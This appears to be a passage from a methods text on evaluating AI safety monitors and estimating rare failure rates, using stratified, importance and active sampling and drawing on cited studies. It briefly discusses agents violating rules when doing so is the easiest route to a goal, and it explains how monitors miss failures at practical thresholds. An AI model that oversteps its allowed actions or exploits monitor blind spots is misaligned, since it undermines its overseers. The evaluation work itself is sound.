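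A test set with equal numbers of violations and permitted actions would have made the judge look almost free of false alarms. The 7.7% violation rate is also specific to these tasks, which the researchers designed so that breaking the rules was the easiest way to reach the goal. If violations make up 0.1% of actions in ordinary work, more than 98% of this judge's alarms would be false. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that precision will change with the violation rate. Recall may change too, because an agent in ordinary use might commit subtler violations than one given an obvious shortcut.

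### Good averages with poor results at the threshold

Developers often compare monitors by their AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study: the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless case. It is also an average over thresholds. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, both recall and the false-alarm rate rise from 0 to 100%. If $R(f)$ is the recall at false-alarm rate $f$, then

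$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

AUROC averages a monitor's catch rate over all false-alarm rates, and most of those rates are too high for anyone to accept in practice. If reviewers can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless cases, only rates from 0 to 1% matter to them, and these contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor could catch nothing at false-alarm rates up to 1%, catch everything at higher rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

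Sateesan and Dushku found a less extreme case. They showed pictures of house numbers to a classifier trained only on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One of the monitor's features was the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many answers. This feature separated the house numbers from the object photographs with an AUROC of 0.836, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers.

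Some ordinary photographs are hard to classify, so they produce high entropy, as the house numbers do. A threshold high enough that the monitor rarely flags ordinary photographs also makes it miss nearly all the house numbers. If a million inputs included 1,000 house numbers, the monitor would catch 28 of them and raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

These results come from one small classifier with about 600,000 parameters, so they are weak evidence about other monitors. But the problem can arise wherever a few harmless inputs are harder or stranger than most failures. Sateesan and Dushku recommend testing each feature at the false-alarm rate the developer intends to use. On images with severely reduced contrast, for example, a single feature caught 82.4% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a method that combined all eight features into one distance caught 27.6%.

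A monitor can also get a high AUROC from information that comes too late to be useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. One of their monitors measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving appreciably. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 on scores from early in each run, when an alarm could still save time.

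### Thresholds that do not transfer

A developer usually sets the alarm threshold on a validation set to get a chosen false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, the developer sets it at the score that 5% of the harmless validation cases exceed. The rate in use will be about 5% only if harmless cases in use have similar scores.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors' thresholds in this way and then measured the false-alarm rate on other successful runs. One monitor, which uses the internal activations of the model controlling the robot, ranked failures well but gave false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs, averaged over three repetitions, instead of 5%. The researchers tested it on held-out tasks, which probably changed the scores of successful runs as well as failed ones.

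The monitor that measures lack of movement came closer to 5%, with false-alarm rates of 7.25% and 7.04% for two different robot models. Each rate is consistent with about 15 false alarms in about 210 successful runs, where a 5% rate would give 10 or 11. The difference could easily be due to chance. This monitor's test was also easier, because its validation and test runs came from the same basic tasks.

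Whether a missed target matters depends on what follows an alarm. In this study, the robot stopped, reset and tried again. Suppose a share $p$ of runs would fail, the monitor catches a share $r$ of them, stopping a failing run early saves $S$ on average, and a false alarm wastes $W$. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{rS}{W}$$

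For the movement monitor and one of the robot models, $p$ was 13.7% and $r$ was 87.9%. The researchers used one reset as the unit and counted a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. An alarm on a failing run saved about 0.09 units, because the alarm usually came after more than half the time had passed. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 units. The break-even rate was therefore 1.01%, so even a threshold that produced exactly 5% false alarms would have been worse than having no monitor.

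That conclusion depends on costs that the researchers chose, and every failure was merely a run that took too long. If an alarm could stop a robot from breaking something, $S$ would be much larger and the monitor might be worth having at 7% or even 26.5%. The calculation is useful for choosing a target before setting the threshold.

Jadhav and colleagues tested alarm thresholds on simulated robots under changes in lighting, objects, camera position and wear. They aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. An existing monitor with a fixed alarm rule raised false alarms on 8.2% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the set of tests. They compared it with a threshold that adjusts after each successful run, rising by 0.045 if the run raised a false alarm and falling by 0.005 if it did not. These adjustments balance when one successful run in ten raises an alarm.

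With the adjusting threshold, the overall false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% in every set of tests. The rate was between 19% and 37% in runs where the lighting and the objects changed together, but runs under the other conditions brought the average down. A developer who relies on an adjusting threshold should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate for each condition.

Failed runs must also be excluded when adjusting the threshold. When Jadhav and colleagues adjusted it after every run, correct alarms on failed runs also raised it. On one set of tasks, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures, compared with 94.1% when they used only successful runs to adjust the threshold.

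To apply the rule, the developer has to know whether each run would have succeeded. If the robot stops at every alarm, the developer can't tell which alarms were false. With low scores the problem is reversed, because outcomes are missing for the cases that raised no alarm. The developer could let a small random share of the runs that raise an alarm continue where that is safe. With a chatbot, reviewers can usually read the blocked request and decide whether it was harmful.

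When failures are rare, the developer can also watch for a shifted threshold without labels, because the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of all inputs that raise an alarm. In the example with a million requests, the monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of all requests and on 0.095% of the harmless ones. If alarms suddenly rise to 0.5% of requests, either the threshold no longer suits the traffic or harmful requests have become much more common, and the developer can tell which from a few dozen labels. This check would usually miss a fall in recall.

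### Boundary testing in software and neural networks

Software engineers have long tested programs at the edges of their rules, a method called *boundary-value testing*. Suppose a program should give a discount to customers aged 65 or over, but the programmer wrote "over 65". The program is wrong only for customers aged exactly 65. A tester who tries ages 64, 65 and 66 will find the mistake, while a random age between 0 and 99 has a 1% chance of exposing it.

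Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, compared several ways of choosing inputs on eight small programs. They inserted faults into each program, including many off-by-one errors like the one about age. They counted a fault as found if at least one input made the faulty program follow a different path through its code from the correct program. One method trained a classifier to recognise when a boundary lies between two inputs and then sampled inputs near the boundaries. They also asked the language model GPT-4o for boundary inputs and, separately, for test inputs in general. Each of these methods produced 50 inputs per program, and averaging the published results gives:

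| Method | Faults found, average of eight programs | Faults found in the aircraft program |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 48% | 29% |
| Learned boundary inputs | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, boundary inputs | 78% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, general inputs | 82% | 45% |

The learned boundary inputs did better than random inputs on seven of the eight programs. On the eighth, which helps aircraft avoid collisions and takes 12 input values, they reached only 16% of the branches in the code, while random inputs reached 87%. The learned inputs had probably clustered around a few boundaries and left most of the program untested.

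Asking GPT-4o for boundary inputs had no clear advantage over asking for general ones. Guo and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o included some boundary values in both cases, so this comparison doesn't show that boundary values are useless. The results suggest that a tester should look for several different boundaries. If 300 near-threshold inputs in a monitor test were all questions about drug doses, the tester would learn little about how an update affects requests about self-harm. The tester can avoid this by sorting the near-threshold requests by subject and testing some from each.

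Boundaries are harder to find in a neural network because they aren't written in its code. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) defines a boundary input for an image classifier as an image for which the classifier gives two or more classes nearly equal probability. The paper's tool, Mimicry, starts with a generated image, such as a handwritten 5, and checks which class the classifier ranks second most likely. If that class is 6, Mimicry mixes features of a 6 into the image and adjusts the mixture until the probabilities of 5 and 6 are almost equal.

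The researchers compared Mimicry with two earlier tools on up to five collections of images. Mimicry's images were closer to the boundary on every collection, although its lead over one of the tools on handwritten digits could have been due to chance. When asked what they could see in the images, people reported one of the two intended classes 88% of the time for handwritten digits, but only 25% of the time for the most complex collection, which included photographs of sharks and birds.

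An image halfway between two classes may have no correct label, so it's unclear whether any answer by the classifier is a failure. Similarly, if a tester edits a request until a monitor scores it exactly 0.8, there may be no correct answer about whether the monitor should raise an alarm. Real requests from the log are less likely to have this problem, though some will also be hard to judge. In ScopeJudge, the five experts disagreed about 11.9% of the actions even though they could see the whole session up to each action.

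Weißl and colleagues didn't compare boundary images with ordinary ones, so their results don't show whether boundary images expose more failures or more serious ones. No published study appears to have compared typical, near-threshold and rare-case inputs on a single AI system. ScopeJudge has the complete labels needed for this comparison, but its judges output only yes or no, so actions can't be ranked by how close they are to the threshold. Researchers could have the judges output scores instead, then draw three samples of equal size, one at random, one from just under the threshold and one from a list of especially serious violations. They could then compare how many missed violations each sample contains and how far each sample's estimate of recall is from the true figure.

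## Getting an unbiased rate from a deliberately skewed sample

A tester who labels mostly high-scoring requests finds many more failures than they would in a random sample, but failures make up a much larger share of the sample than of real use. The tester can correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of request they oversampled. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra people from a small region and then give each of those interviews less weight in the national result.

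In the earlier example, the monitor scored 1,000,000 requests in a day. There were 20 harmful requests among the 990,000 with low scores, 30 among the 9,000 just under the alarm threshold and 50 among the 1,000 that raised alarms. The tester wants to estimate the overall rate of harmful requests, and the true rate is 100 per million.

### Weighting each band by its size

In *stratified sampling*, the tester draws a random sample from each stratum (here, each score band) and combines the results according to the sizes of the strata. Let $W_h$ be the share of all requests that fall in band $h$, $n_h$ the number of requests the tester labels there, and $k_h$ the number of those that are harmful. The estimate of the overall rate is

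$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose the tester labels 1,000 requests from each band and finds 0, 3 and 50 harmful ones. Harmful requests make up 1.8% of the sample, but the weighted estimate is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.009 \times 0.003 + 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.000077$$

or 77 per million.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the true rate. This is because $k_h/n_h$ on average equals the true rate in band $h$, however many requests the tester labels there. The tester can therefore divide the labels among the bands in any way, as long as every band gets at least one. A single estimate can still differ noticeably from the true rate, as the 77 shows.

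### Dividing the labels among the bands

Some divisions give much more precise estimates than others. If $p_h$ is the true rate in band $h$, the standard deviation of a single label there is $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

as long as the tester labels only a small part of each band.

One more label in band $h$ reduces this by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If the reduction were larger in one band than in another, the tester could lower the variance by moving a label to the first band. At the best division, the reduction is therefore the same in every band, which makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$. With $n$ labels in total,

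$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\sigma_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\Big)^2$$

This rule is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the three bands it gives:

| Band | Share of requests ($W_h$) | Harmful ($p_h$) | $\sigma_h$ | $W_h\sigma_h$ | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 99% | 0.002% | 0.0045 | 0.00445 | 86% |
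| Just under the threshold | 0.9% | 0.33% | 0.058 | 0.00052 | 10% |
| Alarms | 0.1% | 5% | 0.218 | 0.00022 | 4% |

The values of $W_h\sigma_h$ add up to 0.00519, so the variance is about $0.000027/n$. With random sampling, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, or about $0.0001/n$, which is 3.7 times as large. Random sampling therefore needs about 3.7 times as many labels for the same precision. With 20,000 labels, the standard error falls from about 71 harmful requests per million to about 37.

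Most of the labels go to the low band, where harmful requests are rarest, because that band is so large that a small error in its estimated rate has a large effect on the overall rate. If the estimate for the low band is off by 1 in 100,000, the overall rate is off by about 10 per million. The same error in the estimate for the alarms changes the overall rate by only 0.01 per million.

Someone who wants to find harmful requests should do almost the opposite:

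| How the tester divides the labels | Harmful requests found per 1,000 labels | Labels needed for the same precision, relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.1 | 100% |
| A third to each band | 18 | 60% |
| Neyman allocation | 2.5 | 27% |
| Alarms only | 50 | No number is enough |

Labelling only the alarms finds 20 times as many harmful requests as Neyman allocation, but it can't measure the overall rate. A tester who needs both examples and a rate should probably plan two samples, or choose a compromise such as the equal split, which gives a less precise rate.

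The tester has to guess the $\sigma_h$ in advance, perhaps from the previous month's labels, but the guesses can be rough. If the tester believes that the low band contains only one harmful request when it actually contains 20, the rule assigns only 57% of the labels to that band, but random sampling would still need 2.8 times as many labels. The savings depend much more on whether the monitor's scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests were equally common in all three bands, Neyman allocation would be the same as proportional allocation and would save no labels.

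### Weighting each input separately

A tester can also give every input its own chance of selection, for instance one that rises smoothly with its score. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that a random use is input $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the tester's draw is $x$. Let $Y(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The *importance weight* of an input is $w(x) = D(x)/q(x)$, and after $n$ independent draws the *importance-sampling* estimate of the failure rate is

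$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,Y(x_i)$$

If the tester draws one kind of request 50 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on that kind gets a weight of 1/50, so 50 such failures count as one.

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, it is enough to look at a single draw. Its expected value is

$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,Y(x) = \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} D(x)\,Y(x)$$

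because $q(x)$ cancels. The right-hand side is the failure rate $p$, provided that the tester has some chance of drawing every input that occurs in use and makes the system fail. When the model's answers are partly random, $Y(x)$ becomes the elicitation probability and the proof is otherwise the same. (Testers can also skew and reweight the model's choice of words instead of its inputs.)

A stratified sample has similar weights. With Neyman allocation, a harmful request from the low band has a weight of $0.99/0.86$, or about 1.15, and an alarm has a weight of about 0.024. One harmful request from the low band therefore counts as much as 48 harmful alarms.

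The tester needs to know $D(x)$ to compute the weights. This is easy when the inputs come from a log, because each of $N$ logged requests has probability $1/N$. It is usually impossible for an invented input, so the clinic's tester would still need a separate estimate of how often parents ask about cold remedies.

In theory, a single draw from the ideal $q$ would be enough to find $p$. This $q$ includes only inputs that cause failures, in proportion to how often those inputs occur, so every draw gives exactly $p$. But to construct it, the tester would have to know all the failures already, which would make testing unnecessary.

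### Using a cheaper model to choose the inputs

The tester can get closer to the ideal by predicting which inputs the model is likely to fail on. In *active testing*, a cheaper model (the *surrogate*) predicts the tested model's error on each input in a large unlabelled pool. The tester samples inputs with a high predicted error more often, and gets labels only for the sampled inputs.

The usual correction is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced in 2021. Suppose the pool contains $N$ inputs and the tester labels $M$ of them, one at a time and without repeats. Before the $m$-th draw, $N-m+1$ inputs remain, and a random choice would pick each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$. Let $u_m$ be this probability divided by the one with which the tester actually chose the $m$-th input, and let $\ell_m$ be the tested model's error on that input, which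 could simply be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + (u_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

If the tester chooses uniformly at random, $u_m$ is always 1 and so is every weight. With a pool of 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, the first input drawn gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely as average to be drawn, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. The factor $(N-M)/(N-m)$ brings the weights closer to 1 as the tester labels more of the pool, because there is less to correct.

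In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. They drew an input more often if the surrogate and the tested model disagreed about it. They mainly tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, mostly on classifying sentences, for example as positive or negative film reviews.

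With up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. A tester using random sampling would need roughly one and a half times as many labels to match this. The smaller Llama model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one. The method worked even when the tester chose inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty, without first running the tested model on the whole pool.

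The method did badly on the film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 reviews on which the model's error was largest, 75% had the wrong label. Either removing the reviews with large errors or using the smaller surrogate solved the problem.

The likely explanation is that the tester rarely draws inputs on which the surrogate and the tested model confidently agree, so each one drawn gets a large weight. If the label then contradicts both models, that weight multiplies a large error and the estimate jumps. This is worrying for anyone looking for rare failures, because a real failure that the surrogate doesn't predict would have the same effect. A surrogate from a different model family may help, since it is less likely to share the tested model's blind spots.

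Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a class. They blame the weights, which magnify every case where the surrogate is confident and the tested model is not. Their alternative is a stratified sample:

1. The surrogate answers each question 10 times.
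2. The tester groups answers with the same meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups, a measure called semantic entropy. It is zero if all 10 answers agree.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the tester sorts the rest into four strata of equal size.
4. The tester divides the labels by an approximate Neyman rule and uses the stratified estimator.

The approximate rule makes the number of labels in a stratum proportional to

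$$N_h\left(\sqrt{c_h(1-c_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the stratum and $c_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's 10 answers that agree with its most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown $\sigma_h$.

On graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5.4 as the tested model and its smaller Nano version as the surrogate, 22 labels from the method gave the same precision as 30 from random sampling. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels, with an average saving of 22.9%. Knowing every $\sigma_h$ exactly would hardly have helped. In one comparison, the approximate rule's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and the exact rule's was 82.8%.

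These savings are much smaller than the 73% in the monitor example. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so with an offset of 0.75, a question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the most certain. In the monitor example, an alarm is about 48 times as likely to be selected as a request with a low score. The offset suits benchmarks on which models often make mistakes, but a tester of rare failures would have to change it, because it would lose most of the benefit of skewing the sample when a monitor can predict those failures fairly well. Neither study tested rare failures, so it's unclear how well surrogates predict them.

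An active-testing estimate can also be biased in practice without looking unreliable. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) repeatedly estimated the accuracy of a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. The typical error of active testing stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points as the number of labels rose from 10 to 100. But beyond about 60 labels, the estimates were consistently too high. The overall error didn't show this bias because the estimates had also become less scattered. A tester with a single estimate and no true value to compare it with can't see such bias, but a separate random sample can reveal it if it is large.

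### Making dangerous encounters frequent in driving tests

Researchers have taken importance sampling furthest in tests of self-driving cars, where crashes are so rare that ordinary driving produces few to study. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a simulation in which the surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At dangerous moments, the simulation makes one nearby car much more likely to do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car being tested, while the other cars continue to drive normally.

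A neural network sets the probability of the hazardous manoeuvre at each such moment. Let $s_k$ be the positions and speeds of the cars at time step $k$, and $u_k$ what the surrounding cars do next. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step,

$$w = \prod_k \frac{D(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $D$ is the probability in ordinary traffic and $q$ the probability in the test. Suppose a driver would cut in at some moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. If the car cuts in and everything else follows ordinary traffic, the run gets a weight of 1/1,000. If the car stays in its lane, the weight is $0.9999/0.9$, or about 1.11.

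In one experiment, the tested car drove 400 metres in each run on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic and in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the skewed traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rate from the skewed runs matched the rate from the ordinary runs within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type of crash. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs, compared with an average of 91,000 skewed ones.

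The saving is a factor of about 2,100, well short of 20,000, because the weights vary. The ordinary runs would contain about 30 crashes and the skewed runs about 290, so each crash in the skewed runs provides only about a tenth as much evidence. The saving fell to a factor of about 940 when each run covered a 25-kilometre trip.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required over 20 million runs on each, more than 100,000 times as many. They had simplified the traffic to keep the number of runs manageable, so this ratio isn't comparable with the results on the simulated highway.

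Some of the same researchers have since built a testing programme around the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for two aims. The *Driving Intelligence Test* estimates the crash rate with skewed traffic and importance weights. The *Behavioral Competency Test* checks whether the car can handle known situations, such as another car cutting in at various distances and speeds. It covers the range of difficulty regardless of how often each case occurs, and does not try to estimate a crash rate.

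A car that passes every case in the competency test gets a certificate with a stated level of confidence. That confidence depends on assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the example of a car cutting in, the researchers simply assume that there are no hidden failures near a case the car has passed. The certificate may be useful as a minimum standard, but it does not measure the car's failure rate.

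Importance weights correct for the difference between skewed and ordinary *simulated* traffic, but not for differences between the simulation and real roads. As evidence that its simulation is realistic, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the frequencies of different crash types fit real statistics.

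The test also relies on a prediction of which moments are dangerous, and that prediction assumes a human driver in place of the tested car. Suppose a self-driving car sometimes swerves into a wall on an empty road. A human driver would be in no danger there, so the test would leave the traffic unchanged. The failure would then appear only at its natural rate and could easily be missed in 91,000 short runs. This is a serious concern because Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

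### Kinds of input the sample never includes

The proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes that every failing input has some chance of being selected. If a kind of input cannot be selected, its failures add nothing to the estimate, and reweighting the other inputs cannot correct for the omission.

Suppose the monitor's tester labels all 10,000 requests at or just under the alarm threshold and ignores the rest. The tester finds 80 harmful requests and calculates a rate of 80 per million, with a standard error of zero because the tester labelled every request in both bands. The true rate is 100 per million, because the low band contains another 20 harmful requests. If the low band contained 200, the true rate would be 280 per million, but the estimate and its standard error would not change.

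Testers can easily leave out a group of requests by accident. A tester who collects suspicious requests with a keyword search might miss every request in another language. The logs might exclude conversations with attached files, as OpenAI's did. Some requests might crash the monitor and never get a score. Collecting more labels won't reveal any of these gaps, and it makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

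Automatic methods can create such gaps. Feng and colleagues trained their neural network to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible, using a penalty that was zero for any run without a crash. In one version, the network trained on traffic it had produced. If it stopped producing a manoeuvre that would have led to a crash, that crash never appeared in the training data and caused no penalty, so the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by training on separate, fixed traffic in which the critical car had a 1% chance of making a hazardous manoeuvre at each dangerous moment and otherwise behaved naturally.

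A kind of input can also be missing from a particular sample by chance. If the tester uses Neyman allocation with 20,000 labels, about 17,160 go to the low band, and there is a 71% chance that none of the requests labeled there is harmful. When that happens, the estimate averages about 80 per million, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 14 instead of the true 37, because the low band appears to contain no harmful requests and so adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty.

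In the other 29% of samples, each harmful request found in the low band adds about 58 per million to the estimate. The average over all samples is exactly 100, as the proof shows, but most individual estimates are too low. The tester can guard against this by applying the rule of three to any stratum without failures. Here, the rule shows that the low band could still contain up to about 173 harmful requests. This is tighter than the bound of 297 the tester got by labelling only 10,000 requests from that band, but it is still loose.

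### Very large weights and a share of random inputs

An input with a tiny chance of selection causes almost as much trouble as one with no chance. Suppose a system always fails on a kind of input that makes up 1 in 1,000 uses, but the tester's method draws this kind only once in a million draws, so each such draw gets a weight of 1,000. The estimated failure rate is still correct on average, but every individual test of 10,000 draws gets it badly wrong. There is a 99% chance that this kind of input never appears, and the estimate then leaves out 1,000 failures per million uses. If it appears once, it adds $1{,}000/10{,}000$ to the estimate, or 100,000 failures per million.

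A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\lambda$ of the test inputs at random from real use. The chance of drawing an input becomes

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = \lambda D(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q(x)$$

and the tester uses this in place of $q(x)$ to calculate every weight. Since $q_{\text{mix}}(x)$ is at least $\lambda D(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$.

With a random share of 10%, the tester draws the neglected kind about once in 10,000 draws, and its weight falls from 1,000 to about 10. The same test now has a 64% chance of including it, and each appearance adds only about 1,000 failures per million to the estimate. The drawback is small, since the weights of other inputs rise by at most 11%. Statisticians typically choose a share between 10% and 50%, according to *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026).

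Lorek and colleagues show how badly importance sampling can fail when a computer chooses $q$ automatically. Their simple example estimates how often a number from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4. A common method fits a new normal distribution to the numbers above 4 and samples from that. The fitted distribution is so narrow that it almost never produces the larger of these numbers. Those numbers have enormous weights when they do appear, so the variance of the estimate is infinite. They also quote the statistician Art Owen, who calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well".

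Several methods were tested on seven harder problems, with true probabilities between about 5 in a million and 4 in 1,000. On five of the problems, one automatic method without a safeguard returned zero or no usable number in at least 19 of 20 runs. The same method never failed this way with the safeguard, which requires the fitted distributions to stay wide enough to keep the estimate's variance finite. But another method with the same safeguard gave estimates that varied substantially from run to run on two problems, so a finite variance doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

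On the rarest of these problems, mixing in 10% random inputs also prevented estimates of zero, and it reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,700 compared with random sampling alone. A similar method that kept the distributions wide reduced the variance by a further factor of about 17. But that safeguard assumes normally distributed inputs, which have no obvious equivalent in conversations with a chatbot, so mixing in random inputs is more practical for language models.

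The random share keeps the estimate unbiased, but it doesn't make rare failures easy to find. Suppose 200 of every million requests are harmful ones written in a code, and only the random share can select them. If a test draws 10% of its 20,000 requests at random, it has only a 33% chance of including any of these. Each one included adds 500 per million to the estimate. If none are included, the estimate is 200 per million too low on average.

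## How many times to run each input

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to decide how many times to run each input. A budget of 10,000 runs could cover 10,000 inputs once or 100 inputs 100 times each. Using more inputs gives a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate, while running each input many times shows which inputs can make the system fail.

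### Measuring an overall rate

Suppose the tester draws $n$ inputs at random from real use and runs each one $m$ times. Let $p$ be the average elicitation probability, which is the overall failure rate, and let $V$ be the variance of the elicitation probabilities across inputs. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of $p$, with variance

$$\frac{V}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)-V}{nm}$$

The first term comes from the choice of inputs, and only more inputs can reduce it. The second comes from the randomness of the answers. With a fixed total of $N = nm$ runs, the variance is

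$$\frac{1}{N}\left[p(1-p) + (m-1)V\right]$$

One run per input is therefore best, unless every input is equally likely to cause a failure. In that case $V$ is zero and the choice makes no difference.

For example, suppose the clinic's chatbot fails 5% of the time on 2% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, and $V$ is 0.000049. On average, 10,000 runs give:

| | 10,000 inputs, once each | 100 inputs, 100 times each |
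|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the failure rate | 0.032 percentage points | 0.076 percentage points |
| Inputs in the test that can cause a failure | 200 | 2 |
| Inputs seen to cause a failure | 10 | 2 |

The second plan would need almost six times as many runs to match the precision of the first. A tester who treats the second plan's 10,000 answers as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.032 points, less than half the true figure.

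Repeating inputs adds little variance if no input fails often. If the highest elicitation probability is 1%, ten runs per input raise the variance by at most 9%.

Repetition can also pay off when inputs are expensive. If preparing an input costs $C$, and running it once and grading the answer costs $c$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)-V}{V}}$$

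runs per input. If a pharmacist's time makes each new input cost 20 times as much as a run, the clinic should run each input about 20 times.

### Finding which inputs can fail

In the table, running more inputs also exposed more of the ones that can fail. This is generally true when getting new random inputs takes no extra work, because an input that has already passed once is, on average, less likely to fail than a new one.

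Running each input more than once matters when the list of inputs is fixed, as with a benchmark or a set of rare cases written by experts. If 200 of 10,000 inputs can cause a failure and one run of each exposes 10 of them, the other 190 still look safe. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an input fail if it fails 5% of the time, and about 3,000 if it fails once in 1,000 answers.

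In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a few runs can miss. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on all 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. They ran each prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate test.

| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
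|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The longer test barely changed the rate of unsafe responses, but it doubled the number of prompts that failed at least once for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. This can happen when each prompt fails rarely. Suppose 100 prompts each fail 1% of the time. Running each one five times produces about five failures, usually on five different prompts. The tester misses the other 95 prompts but still measures the correct failure rate of 1% (five failures in 500 runs).

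Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen never failed in five runs, 790 (16.0%) produced a failure in the longer test. For Gemma, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%). Broadwater and Broadwater call these *hidden failures*. There were probably more hidden failures, since even 150 runs would miss about 22% of prompts that fail 1% of the time.

### Choosing which clean prompts to run again

Running every clean Qwen prompt another 150 times takes about 740,000 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of these prompts were most likely to fail, so that a tester could run those first.

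They trained a model on the results of the five-run test. It represented each prompt by 35 simple measures of its text and an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. To keep the model from relying on prompts in the same intent category, they scored each prompt with a version trained without them. They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs.

For Qwen, the top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures. For Gemma, it contained 18.7%. A random tenth would contain 10% on average. Some much simpler rankings did almost as well:

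| Ranking method | Qwen: hidden failures in top 493 prompts | Gemma: hidden failures in top 561 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Trained model | 201 | 40 |
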